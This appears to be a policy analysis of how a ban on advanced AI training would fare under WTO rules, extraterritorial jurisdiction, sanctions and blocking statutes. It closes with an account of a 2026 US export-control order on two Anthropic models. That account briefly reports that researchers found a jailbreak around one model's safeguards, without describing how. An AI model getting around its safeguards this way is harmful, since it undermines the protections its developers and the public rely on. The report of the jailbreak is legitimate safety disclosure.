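| Ban on chip exports to outsiders | No export bans (GATT XI); equal treatment of all members (GATT I) | Security (GATT XXI); human life (GATT XX) | Uncertain, but easier to defend against a military rival |
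| Trade sanctions on states that refuse to join | Equal treatment of all members (GATT I, GATS II); no import or export bans (GATT XI) | Security (GATT XXI, GATS XIV bis) | Probably unlawful without an international emergency or a UN Security Council decision |
| Exemptions for members | Equal treatment of all members (GATT I, GATS II) | Human life (GATT XX, GATS XIV) | Probably lawful if outsiders with equally strict controls also qualify |

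A ban on training AI at home is the easiest part to defend, because GATT mainly regulates trade and does not oblige any country to produce anything. Lawyers have debated whether oil producers' output quotas amount to export limits, but no WTO panel has ruled that they do.

A complainant would have a slightly stronger case under GATS. A ban on training might count as a quota of zero when training is sold as a service, for example if Google trains a model for a French bank, but not when OpenAI trains a model for itself. However, under a footnote to Article XVI, the article's rule on the quantity of services does not cover limits on inputs, and training compute is an input to a chatbot. A compute cap also leaves any number of companies free to sell services based on smaller models. The domestic parts of MIRI's draft and the Sanders–Casar bill therefore face little risk from trade law.

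A ban on selling foreign AI models, such as Mistral's or Moonshot's, in the United States would restrict trade directly. In 1994, the United States promised open access for computer services, including data processing. That was long before companies sold chatbots, and no WTO panel has decided whether the promise covers them. But in a 2009 case about music, the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's promise on distributing sound recordings covered downloads as well as discs. It could similarly decide that "data processing" includes answering questions with an AI model.

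The United States would then rely on the exceptions. *EC–Asbestos* (2001) would help it more than the gambling case. Canada had challenged a French ban on asbestos, and the Appellate Body upheld the ban as necessary to protect human life. It said France could choose its own level of protection, and a government may rely on a respected scientific opinion even if most scientists disagree. Supporters of an AI ban could cite Hinton and Bengio for such an opinion. However, asbestos had already killed people, while the case against superintelligence rests on a forecast.

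A complainant would probably propose testing and licensing as an alternative to a ban. The United States could answer that licensing would not give it the protection it wants, because no test can yet show whether a highly capable model is safe. That argument would be much weaker if the United States licensed American models based on such tests.

An exemption for existing models could create the same problem as the horse-racing exemption. Suppose a law prohibited advanced models released after 2027 but left older ones on sale. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while Mistral could not launch a model just as capable. The law would not mention nationality, but most of the companies it protected from competition would be American. Congress could reduce this risk by applying the same limit to old and new models, though it would then have to ban products that millions of people use.

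### What counts as security

For the other parts of a ban, governments would rely mainly on the security exception. Article XXI of GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in any of three situations:

- the action relates to nuclear materials;
- it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment;
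- the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

GATS Article XIV bis has nearly the same list for services. Both agreements also allow members to act to carry out their duties under the UN Charter. A Security Council resolution against building superintelligence, if no permanent member vetoed it, could therefore justify almost any trade measure it required.

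The United States holds that the words "which it considers" let each country judge its own security. It told the WTO in 2023 that such questions are political and that no panel can review them. This view has a long history. In 1949, Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences discriminated against it. The other members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one without deciding whether the licences would have broken the ordinary rules (Jaffe 2026, *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*).

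Most other large traders, including China and the European Union, think a panel can review a country's claim that it acted for its security. The best reason, which Ukraine gave in a case against Russia, is that a defending country with the last word would be deciding its own case. But a panel of trade experts is badly placed to tell a government that it is wrong about a threat to its people. Panels have tried to leave most of that judgement to governments while checking that the exception's conditions apply.

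In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide whether there was a war or other emergency, but that a country may largely decide for itself what its security requires, as long as it acts in good faith and the measure is plausibly connected to the threat. Relations between the two countries had plainly broken down after 2014, so Russia won, even though Ukraine blamed Russia for the conflict.

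A year later, a panel applied the plausibility test to Saudi Arabia, which was in a bitter dispute with Qatar. The panel accepted that there was an emergency, and it accepted Saudi rules that kept Qataris from hiring Saudi lawyers to protect their intellectual property. But it saw no plausible connection between Saudi security and the refusal to prosecute a company that pirated a Qatari broadcaster's programmes.

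The United States lost two sets of cases in December 2022. In *US–Steel and Aluminum*, it defended its tariffs by saying that the armed forces and critical infrastructure needed a healthy domestic metals industry. The panels did not think this was an emergency. In *US–Origin Marking*, it defended a rule that goods from Hong Kong be labeled "China", citing Beijing's repression there. That panel said an emergency meant a "breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states", and that relations over Hong Kong had not reached that point.

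A country could probably convince a panel that an attempt to build superintelligence abroad threatened its essential security, since no panel has yet rejected a country's account of its security interests. It would have more trouble fitting the threat into one of the three situations. GATT has a clause for nuclear materials because its drafters already knew about the atomic bomb, but it has no such clause for AI. The government would have to show that AI chips qualify as military supplies, or wait for an emergency.

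### China's complaint about American chip controls

China's December 2022 complaint against the American chip controls (DS615) would test much of this if it reached a panel. China says the United States is using security as an excuse to keep its technological lead, and that the foreign direct product rule forces other countries to join in. The main claims concern GATT Articles I and XI, but China also cites the WTO agreements on services, intellectual property and investment. It has expanded the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. The two governments agreed to consultations, but the case had not gone to a panel when Jaffe's article appeared in 2026.

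Under Article I, a country that gives an advantage to exports bound for one country must give the same advantage to exports bound for every other member. The United States lets some countries buy chips that it denies to China, which looks like a breach. Article XI forbids members to ban or restrict exports, including through "export licences". In 1988, a panel found that Japan had broken this rule because its licences for semiconductor exports took up to three months. A later panel held that any licence officials can refuse is a restriction, and officials can refuse American chip licences.

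On those precedents, China has a good argument that the United States needs an exception, though Jaffe concludes that the case is a close call. No GATT or WTO panel has ever decided whether security-based export controls break Articles I and XI, and Jaffe finds the related rulings contradictory. Governments have usually gone straight to the security exception, as they did in 1949. Countries have used such controls for so long that many officials assume they are legal.

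He also thinks the United States should rely on the clause about military supplies, because it does not require an emergency. Reports that the Chinese armed forces have obtained Nvidia chips would help show that ordinary commercial chips can supply a military establishment. No panel has interpreted this clause in a contested case, so nobody knows how close the connection to the armed forces must be.

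The military clause suits the existing controls better than it would a global ban. The current rules focus on China and a few other rivals. Under a ban, the United States and its allies would also have to refuse chips to Brazil or Switzerland if they stayed outside, although neither country poses much military threat to the United States. The exception in GATT Article XX for measures necessary to protect human life fits the purpose of a ban better. But it has no words like "which it considers", so a panel would decide whether the ban was necessary and whether it discriminated unjustifiably.

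A ban would be easier to defend than the existing controls because it would stop American companies too. That would greatly weaken China's main accusation, which is that the United States wants to stay ahead. Under the current policy, China can also object that a payment to the US government doesn't make Nvidia's chips less dangerous.

China's rare-earth licences are open to the same objection under Article XI. In 2014, the United States, the European Union and Japan won a WTO case against earlier Chinese limits on rare-earth exports, although China had defended them on environmental rather than security grounds. If a panel gave the United States a very broad right to restrict chips for security reasons, China could claim the same right for the metals that American factories need.

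### Punishing outsiders and exempting members

Trade sanctions on countries that merely refuse to join would be harder to defend than a refusal to sell them chips. A tariff on Brazilian coffee could help stop a training run only by putting pressure on the Brazilian government. Under *US–Origin Marking*, even a serious disagreement about AI policy would not be an emergency. That might change if intelligence agencies had good evidence that a country was close to building superintelligence. MIRI's last resort, action against an active project, is therefore easier to defend under trade law than general pressure on countries to sign.

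The treaty's members would also want to exempt one another from the ban's trade restrictions. The treaty alone would not justify this, because countries outside it keep their rights under GATT and GATS. Jaffe cites WTO guidance that WTO members must notify restrictions they impose under other treaties and find a WTO provision that justifies them. The treaty's members also could not simply call themselves a free-trade area, which may give its own members better terms. Howse (2026) explains in *The World Trade Organization After Trump* that a free-trade area must remove barriers on all, or almost all, products, and a deal about chips and AI would not.

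*US–Shrimp* shows how the members could draft the exemptions. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishermen to use a device that lets sea turtles escape from nets. In 1998, the Appellate Body ruled against the United States, partly because it demanded essentially the same programme from every country and had negotiated seriously with some exporters but not others. The United States then accepted other programmes that protected turtles equally well and tried to negotiate with the countries it had neglected. When Malaysia complained again, the Appellate Body upheld the revised policy in 2001.

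By that reasoning, members of a ban should judge other countries by their controls, not by whether they have signed. If Switzerland stayed out but limited training to 10²⁴ FLOP and admitted inspectors, members should let it buy chips on the same terms as a member. That would also be sensible policy, since such a country would pose no more danger than a member.

WTO members could remove the doubt by granting a waiver. They did this in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, under which participating countries trade rough diamonds only with one another to keep rebel groups from selling them. The waiver excused the participants from the GATT rules on equal treatment and trade bans. A waiver for chips would be harder to get, because members normally decide by consensus and China could object.

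### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful treaty that restricts trade with countries outside it. It phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, at first mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Its drafters worried that factories would move to countries that had not joined, much as opponents of an AI ban worry that data centres would.

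Members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to bar products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could therefore make CFCs for its own use but could not profit much from selling them or the appliances that needed them. South Korea, which exported cars and household appliances, joined in 1992.

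The treaty also allowed members to extend the restrictions to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. The members decided in 1993 that this was impractical, because customs officers could not tell which boards had been cleaned that way. An AI ban would face the same problem with software or drug designs that an outsider produced with a prohibited model.

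No country has challenged the protocol's trade rules under GATT or at the WTO. A GATT lawyer advised the negotiators that GATT's existing exceptions could cover these rules, and the protocol let members trade with a non-member that could show it was complying. But the lack of a challenge is weak evidence that the rules are lawful, because the countries most likely to complain joined the protocol instead. Every member of the United Nations is now a party.

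They joined partly because they could give up CFCs and still have refrigeration. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. Developing countries got ten extra years for most of the cuts, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay these countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also could not take effect until at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no small group had to act alone.

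An AI treaty could copy the fund, the delay and the threshold, but it could not offer an equally good substitute for what it bans. Existing models and specialised medical software, both of which MIRI's draft permits, would give countries many of AI's benefits. However, a government that wants the most capable AI for its armed forces or its economy wants it because nothing else can do the same things. It could also use the model at home without exporting anything, whereas a maker of CFC refrigerators needed foreign customers to profit from the members' restraint. The treaty would therefore have to rely more on the threat to withhold chips than the CFC treaty relied on trade restrictions in the 1990s.

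### What a ruling can achieve without an Appellate Body

If the WTO rules that an American law breaks trade rules, the law stays in force, but the US is given time to change it. If it doesn't, the country that won the case can eventually be allowed to retaliate. According to Howse, lawful retaliation must wait until there is a binding ruling and a reasonable period to comply has passed, which can take up to 18 months. Before 1995, the losing country could block a ruling. The founders of the WTO ended that by making rulings binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them.

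The losing country has since regained much of its old veto. The United States blocked the appointment of new Appellate Body judges, and the body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A panel's ruling cannot become binding while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing. The United States did this in January 2023 with the rulings on metal tariffs and Hong Kong labels, and it could do the same if China won its case about chips.

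Some earlier cases stopped before a ruling, including the European complaint over American sanctions on trade with Cuba. Even a ruling that never becomes binding gives other governments a reasoned judgement to cite and makes it harder for the losing country to claim that everyone accepts its view of the law. In 2021, the European Union also gave itself the power to retaliate against a country that blocks a case in this way. Howse argues that the WTO has always had to accommodate powerful members and remains useful as a place to negotiate, which is a fair description of what an outsider could expect.

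China would probably not wait for a WTO ruling, since it gets faster results by restricting rare earth exports. Smaller countries outside the coalition lack that leverage, so the loss of binding appeals hurts them more.

America's allies are more exposed to WTO law than the United States is. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and China have joined a temporary arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals in place of the Appellate Body and issue binding decisions, but the United States has not. If an AI ban led the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling machines to China, China could get a final ruling against the European Union and the right to retaliate, even though it could get neither against the United States for the same policy.

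## US sanctions on allies' companies: the 1982 gas pipeline and Cuba

To enforce a ban on AI, someone would have to stop work in countries that had not agreed to it. The United States has given orders to foreign companies before, including its allies' companies. In 1982, it told European manufacturers not to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. A 1996 law lets Americans sue foreign companies for using property that Cuba confiscated. In both cases, allied governments forbade their companies to comply.

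### When a state may make rules for people abroad

To regulate someone, a state needs a recognised link to that person or to what they do. Governments everywhere accept territory and nationality as links, but they often disagree about others.

- **Territory.** A state can regulate what happens inside its borders, whoever does it.
- **Nationality.** A state can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice looked mainly to a company's place of incorporation and registered office, not to its shareholders' nationality.
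- **Effects.** A state can regulate foreign conduct that does direct, foreseeable and substantial harm at home. American courts developed this ground largely to deal with foreign price-fixing.
- **Protection of the state.** A state can punish foreign acts that threaten its security or the working of its government, such as forging its currency, if most legal systems treat such acts as crimes.
- **Universal crimes.** Any state can prosecute piracy, genocide and a few other crimes, wherever they happen.

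A state may not send its police abroad to enforce a rule, even a valid one. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, an international court held that Turkey could try a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas that killed eight Turks. It also said that no state may use its power on another's territory without permission. Turkey was able to try the officer only because his ship had sailed on to Constantinople.

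### The Siberian gas pipeline

In the early 1980s, European companies were selling the Soviet Union turbines and compressors for a pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared that the gas would earn Moscow hard currency and let it threaten its customers. Europeans wanted to depend less on OPEC oil and also wanted the work. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that Soviet orders for this and other pipelines might total $10–15 billion in the first half of the decade.

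Poland's communist government imposed martial law on 13 December 1981. On 29 December, President Reagan responded by stopping American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. This hurt European manufacturers whose turbines used rotors from General Electric. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the rotors under licence, and foreign subsidiaries of American companies could still sell to the Soviets.

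On 22 June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign affiliates and to foreign companies using American patents and licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982). The ban applied to contracts the companies had already signed.

The European Community (1982) sent Washington a legal protest on 12 August. It argued that the companies were European and working in Europe, so neither territory nor nationality gave the United States authority over them. Their use of American-designed parts did not create that authority, the Community said, because "goods and technology do not have any nationality". It also argued that no one could seriously claim that selling a compressor to Siberia did direct and substantial harm inside the United States. The Community added that Reagan had not relied on protection of the state, since he had used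 the foreign-policy section of the export law instead of the national-security section.

In its protest, the Community also accused the United States of a double standard. American law forbade American companies to join other countries' boycotts, but Washington was now forcing European companies to join its own. The Community also doubted that the policy would work, arguing that the Soviets could finish the pipeline with their own equipment and that the ban would encourage them to build better turbines. ASML now similarly warns that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese chipmaking.

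Britain and France had already begun to act. On 2 August, the British trade secretary used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to order four companies not to comply with the American rules, including John Brown Engineering, which was building turbines for the pipeline. France went further. Dresser Industries of Dallas had told its French subsidiary, Dresser-France, to stop work, but on 23 August the French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services. Three days later, a ship left Le Havre with three of the subsidiary's compressors. The United States immediately cut Dresser-France off from American goods and technology, and later penalised British, Italian and German suppliers too.

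A Dutch court reached the same result on 17 September. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, from Sensor, a Dutch company owned by a Houston company. The geophones were for the Soviet Union, and Sensor refused to deliver them because of the American ban.

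The court ordered Sensor to deliver or pay a daily penalty. It held that Sensor was Dutch under a treaty between the United States and the Netherlands, regardless of who owned it. It also found that a state's right to make rules to protect itself did not cover an American foreign-policy aim, and that the sale would have no direct and unlawful effect in the United States. But it left some room for rules against Americans who set up a foreign company just to evade an embargo.

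Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982. He announced that the allies had agreed to study and tighten their policies on trade with the Soviet bloc, although France denied being part of any such deal. Gas deliveries began in 1984, as planned.

### Helms-Burton and the Cuban embargo

In February 1996, Cuba shot down two civilian planes flown by Cuban exiles from Miami. Congress responded with the Helms-Burton Act. Title III lets Americans whose property Cuba expropriated sue anyone who "traffics" in it, potentially for three times the value of their claim (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Supreme Court Permits Claims Against Cruise Lines for Using Cuban Docks*). A Spanish company running a hotel on confiscated land could face a lawsuit in Florida. Title IV bars the executives of such companies from entering the United States.

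The European Union complained to the WTO in May 1996 and that November passed a blocking statute, a law that forbids people and companies to obey another state's extraterritorial rules. It covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex, which now contains American laws on Cuba and Iran. EU courts may not enforce judgments based on those laws, and a company that loses money because of them can sue in Europe to recover it.

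Such laws can leave a subsidiary unable to obey both American law and the law of the country where it operates. In 1997, Wal-Mart's Canadian stores stopped selling Cuban-made pyjamas to comply with American law, then resumed sales because Canadian law forbade them to comply.

The United States and the EU settled in April 1997. The EU suspended its WTO complaint, and the Clinton administration agreed to keep suspending the right to sue under Title III and to ask Congress for the power to waive Title IV. Congress never granted it, but successive presidents kept Title III suspended for 22 years. President Trump let the suspension lapse in May 2019.

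The Supreme Court has since made these lawsuits easier. On 21 May 2026, it let an American company that had operated docks in Havana sue four cruise lines, including one based in Switzerland, for using them. A month later, it ruled 6–3 that a Cuban state company could not claim a foreign state's usual immunity. Exxon is seeking more than $1 billion from that company, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court boosts Exxon’s bid to get compensation from Cuba* (2026).

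Europe's settlement depended on each president choosing to renew it. An ally that relied on a presidential exemption from an American AI ban would also run the risk that a president might not renew it.

### Iran and the limits of a blocking statute

In May 2018, President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and began restoring American sanctions. Some of these were secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealing with a third country even when no American is involved. The EU still supported the agreement, so in August it added the restored sanctions to its blocking statute.

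Large European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up its share of a huge gas field. It had explained in May that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. Maersk, Siemens and Peugeot also wound down their business there. European governments set up a company called INSTEX to arrange trade without dollars. It completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in 2020, before they closed it in 2023.

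A company can usually avoid breaking the statute by saying that it left because the business was no longer worth the risk. *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* tested the limits of this excuse. The Iranian state bank bought telephone and internet services for its Hamburg branch from a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, which earned about half its revenue in the United States. In November 2018, soon after the American sanctions returned, the subsidiary cancelled the contracts without giving a reason. A German court initially allowed the subsidiary to cancel, provided it gave ordinary notice.

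Advocate General Hogan, who advised the EU's top court, thought such a cancellation should be invalid unless the company could show another reason for it, according to Polieri and Nazar. The court mostly agreed. It ruled in December 2021 that a customer can rely on the statute in an ordinary lawsuit, and that if the evidence suggests the supplier was obeying American sanctions, the supplier has to prove it was not.

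But the court added an exception that helps the largest companies most. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021) explains that the ban on compliance must not cause a company disproportionate economic loss. National courts must weigh that loss and consider whether the company asked the European Commission for permission to comply. A company with a large American business can therefore argue that losing that business would be disproportionate to the harm an Iranian customer would suffer.

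The US penalties are also much larger. Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 for breaking the statute, while the French bank BNP Paribas paid the United States almost $9 billion in 2014 for handling payments connected with Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

Blocking statutes sometimes work when little money is at stake. In 2007, the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American fund was buying it. Austria began proceedings under the statute, the United States granted an exemption, and the bank reopened the accounts.

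Companies obeyed their governments much more in 1982, when governments gave direct orders to named companies with goods ready to ship. Those companies also had less to lose than Total did, because the American penalties did not cut them off from the dollar. If the United States tried to stop Mistral from training a model, a French order to continue would probably overcome the caution of the company's lawyers, but it would not replace lost chips, cloud services or American investors. The EU statute covers only the laws it lists, so it would not forbid European companies to obey the American AI ban until the Commission added the ban to the list.

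### China's blocking rules

China now has several laws of this kind. Blocking rules issued in January 2021 let the Commerce Ministry forbid people in China to obey a particular foreign measure. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions. In April 2026, the cabinet added Decree 835, which covers improper foreign jurisdiction in general, not just sanctions.

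The ministry first used its blocking rules on 2 May 2026, against American sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order binds Chinese companies, foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreigners in China. Two weeks later, the Justice Ministry used Decree 835 to forbid anyone to help an EU investigation of subsidies to Nuctech, which makes security scanners. Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026) reports that the Justice Ministry ruled against a similar investigation of a Chinese e-commerce group in August.

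Decree 835 may reach further than the blocking rules because it is not limited to people in China. Debevoise considers it unclear what the decree requires of foreigners outside China. According to the law firm Reed Smith, China can put foreigners who promote or carry out such measures on a "Malicious Entity List", with possible penalties including frozen assets, trade bans and refusal of entry.

Chinese courts have also made a foreign company pay for following American rules. In 2022, a Singaporean shipping company agreed to carry Hikvision surveillance equipment to Panama for Hikvision's Hong Kong subsidiary. Hikvision was on an American export blacklist, and some of the equipment was going on to Venezuela and Nicaragua. When the subsidiary refused to name the final users, the shipping company sent everything back to Shanghai.

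The Shanghai Maritime Court ordered the carrier to pay the full value of the cargo plus interest. The contract specified Singapore law and neither party was from mainland China, but the court held that Chinese sanctions law took priority. China's Supreme People's Court published the ruling in June 2026 as a guide for other courts, according to Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) reports that the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks face similar claims for about $40 million over a blocked payment.

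These laws have limits. Casares-Lauritsen, in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives*, finds that companies are most likely to have to pay damages when they do more than foreign law clearly requires and China can reach their assets or staff. China's own banks are also cautious. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026), the country's financial regulator advised the largest banks to pause new loans to the same refineries before the May order told companies to ignore the American sanctions. The regulator apparently did not want those banks to lose access to dollars.

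Under an American AI ban, a cloud company in Singapore could be sued in Shanghai if it cut off a Chinese developer, or lose its supply of Nvidia chips if it kept serving the developer. Most companies with few assets in China would probably obey the Americans, but a carmaker or bank with large Chinese operations might not.

### What American courts and police could do

The presumption that would confine the Sanders–Casar bill to the United States is hard to overcome. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia wanted to sue in New York for fraud, because some of the alleged deception took place in Florida. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not, because the securities law contained nothing about purchases abroad and so covered only shares listed on American exchanges or bought in the United States.

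*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the test in two steps. A court first asks whether Congress clearly indicated that the law applies abroad. If not, the court asks whether the conduct the law is mainly about happened in the United States. The Community, which had protested against American jurisdiction in 1982, sued a cigarette company under an American racketeering law over money laundering. It lost because private plaintiffs under that law must show an injury in the United States.

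For a ban on training AI, the second step would probably depend on where the chips are. An engineer in London who starts a training run on servers in Iowa could break American law even if Congress never mentioned foreign conduct. Congress would need to write an explicit clause covering conduct abroad to reach a run on French servers. American courts would apply that clause even if it went further than international law allows.

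The government would still have to catch the offender. It could arrest a foreign engineer who visited the United States, or ask another country to extradite one. In December 2018 Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request, over claims that she had misled a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. China detained two Canadians within days and held them until Meng went home almost three years later. An ally that helped enforce an American AI ban could expect similar treatment.

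Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. France could not send an engineer to the United States for work that French law permits, and it does not extradite its own citizens there anyway.

### Three developers outside the United States

The table shows how these rules would apply to a London lab owned by an American company, a French company with American-designed chips, and a Gulf company with Chinese chips, if Congress explicitly extended a ban on large training runs to all of them.

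| Developer | Where the US claim is strong | Where it is contested | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company's London lab | The parent company's actions; runs on servers in the United States | Orders to a British subsidiary | Orders to British staff who move to a British employer |
| French company with US-designed chips | Future sales of chips and cloud services from the United States | Resale of chips already in France | What the company trains on its own chips |
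| Gulf company with Chinese chips | American investors, staff and suppliers | Payments that pass through American banks | Whether the company may use its chips |

The London lab is the easiest of the three to stop. If it is a branch, it is part of an American company, and Congress can regulate what that company does everywhere. A British subsidiary, such as Google DeepMind, raises the problem the Dutch court faced in *Sensor*. Britain could order it to carry on, as it ordered John Brown. But Congress could forbid the parent in California to pay for the work or provide computing power, and Britain could not requisition servers in Iowa the way France could requisition three finished compressors.

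The United States has a good claim to block further shipments of chips to the French company, but a poor claim to control how the company uses the chips it already has. American export rules do apply to goods after sale, including chips covered by the foreign direct product rule, but the Community rejected the basis for such claims in 1982. Nvidia could instead make buyers promise not to train prohibited models. The Community also objected to this kind of arrangement, arguing that governments should not use private contracts to get around the limits on their authority, and a French court might well agree.

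The American claim is weakest against the Gulf company, because the United States has to trace it through several other countries. Washington would rely on the Commerce Department's claim that Huawei's Ascend chips probably broke American export rules. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) tells companies "in the United States and abroad" that users of the chips could face fines, prison or the loss of American exports. It exempts people who obtain a chip only to analyse what it can do. Even if a chip did break American rules when Huawei ordered it, that is a weak reason to control what a Saudi company later trains in Riyadh.

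Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reports China's warning that anyone helping to implement the guidance could break Chinese sanctions law. That week, with Malaysia caught between China and the United States, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to deploy Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. The Gulf company might back down as quickly if it also wanted Nvidia chips, but it would be making a commercial choice, not accepting American jurisdiction.

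The United States can also pressure the company's government. A law signed in September 2026 allows tariffs of up to 100% on countries that import Russian oil or gas, according to Global Times' *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law* (2026). The United States could impose a similar tariff on countries that host illegal training runs without claiming authority over foreign engineers. It would have to justify the tariff under trade law, and the WTO's security exception probably would not cover it without an emergency.

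### Whether a danger to everyone justifies wider authority

Supporters of a ban could say that these precedents are irrelevant because Europe's purchases of Soviet gas did not endanger American lives, whereas everyone in the United States might die if a laboratory in Riyadh lost control of a superintelligence. If a state can punish foreign price-fixing because it raises prices at home, it seems odd that it cannot punish something that could kill its whole population.

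This is a serious argument, and it gives the United States a better claim than it had in 1982. Congress could rely openly on national security, which Reagan did not do. The harm would be substantial, but it would be hard to show that it was a direct and foreseeable result of a particular training run. An intelligence report that a developer was about to build a dangerous system would be much stronger evidence than the size of the run. Many existing models already exceed MIRI's limit, so exceeding it would not be enough to show that harm was foreseeable.

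If the danger lets Congress regulate Mistral, every other country would have the same authority. China's legislature could regulate OpenAI, and the Maldives could make it a crime to burn coal in West Virginia, because rising seas threaten to cover the islands. Most governments, including that of the United States, would reject those claims.

International law has usually handled such dangers by placing duties on the country where the activity happens. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farms in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that Canada was responsible for preventing serious harm across the border, and the tribunal, rather than Congress, set controls on the smelter. But the case took more than a decade to settle, and both governments had agreed to arbitration. Supporters of an AI ban could fairly reply that they cannot wait for damage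 to occur before bringing a claim.

Nuclear weapons also threaten people far beyond the state that builds them, yet building one is not a universal crime. Instead, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required every country to pass laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The requirement applied worldwide without letting any one country legislate for the rest. An AI resolution could do the same if China and the other permanent members allowed it.

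### What a treaty or matching laws would change

Most of the legal problems among allies would disappear if they passed matching laws. If Britain adopted the same limit on training, British inspectors could close the London lab under British law, whoever owned it. France could prosecute Mistral's managers in French courts. Either country could also extradite people it did not want to try itself, subject to the usual exceptions. No government would need to use a blocking statute, because foreign rules would require nothing of its companies that its own law did not already require.

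The allies' laws would also slightly strengthen the US claim against outsiders. Jurisdiction based on protection of the state covers acts that legal systems generally treat as crimes, and almost no legal system now treats a large training run as a crime. If 40 countries made it one, the United States could argue more convincingly that it was enforcing a shared standard. The Gulf state could still answer that it had never accepted that standard.

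A treaty could add a duty to prosecute or extradite suspects, as the 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking does. An engineer who trained a banned model in Riyadh could face trial after landing in Paris, even if Saudi Arabia had not joined. Saudi Arabia would probably protest, especially if the work was lawful there and the engineer was acting for the government. The treaty would have a stronger legal basis if it applied this duty to members' own citizens wherever they worked, and to people who secretly supplied an illegal project from a member's territory.

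## The June 2026 US order cutting foreigners off from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two of the world's most capable AI models, and within hours both were unavailable everywhere. The United States only had to give an order to an American company, whereas in the pipeline and Cuba disputes it had given orders to companies in other countries, whose governments told them to disobey. The order to Anthropic lasted 18 days. It was the first use of export controls to cut off access to an AI model, and it alarmed allies whose cooperation an AI ban would need.

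### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and refused many requests about hacking. Mythos refused fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that find and fix weaknesses in software.

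Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The government learned of their report. An official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

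Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June. It required the company to have a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered foreign tourists in New York, British government testers and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

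Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Mythos became available again first, although it had the weaker safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

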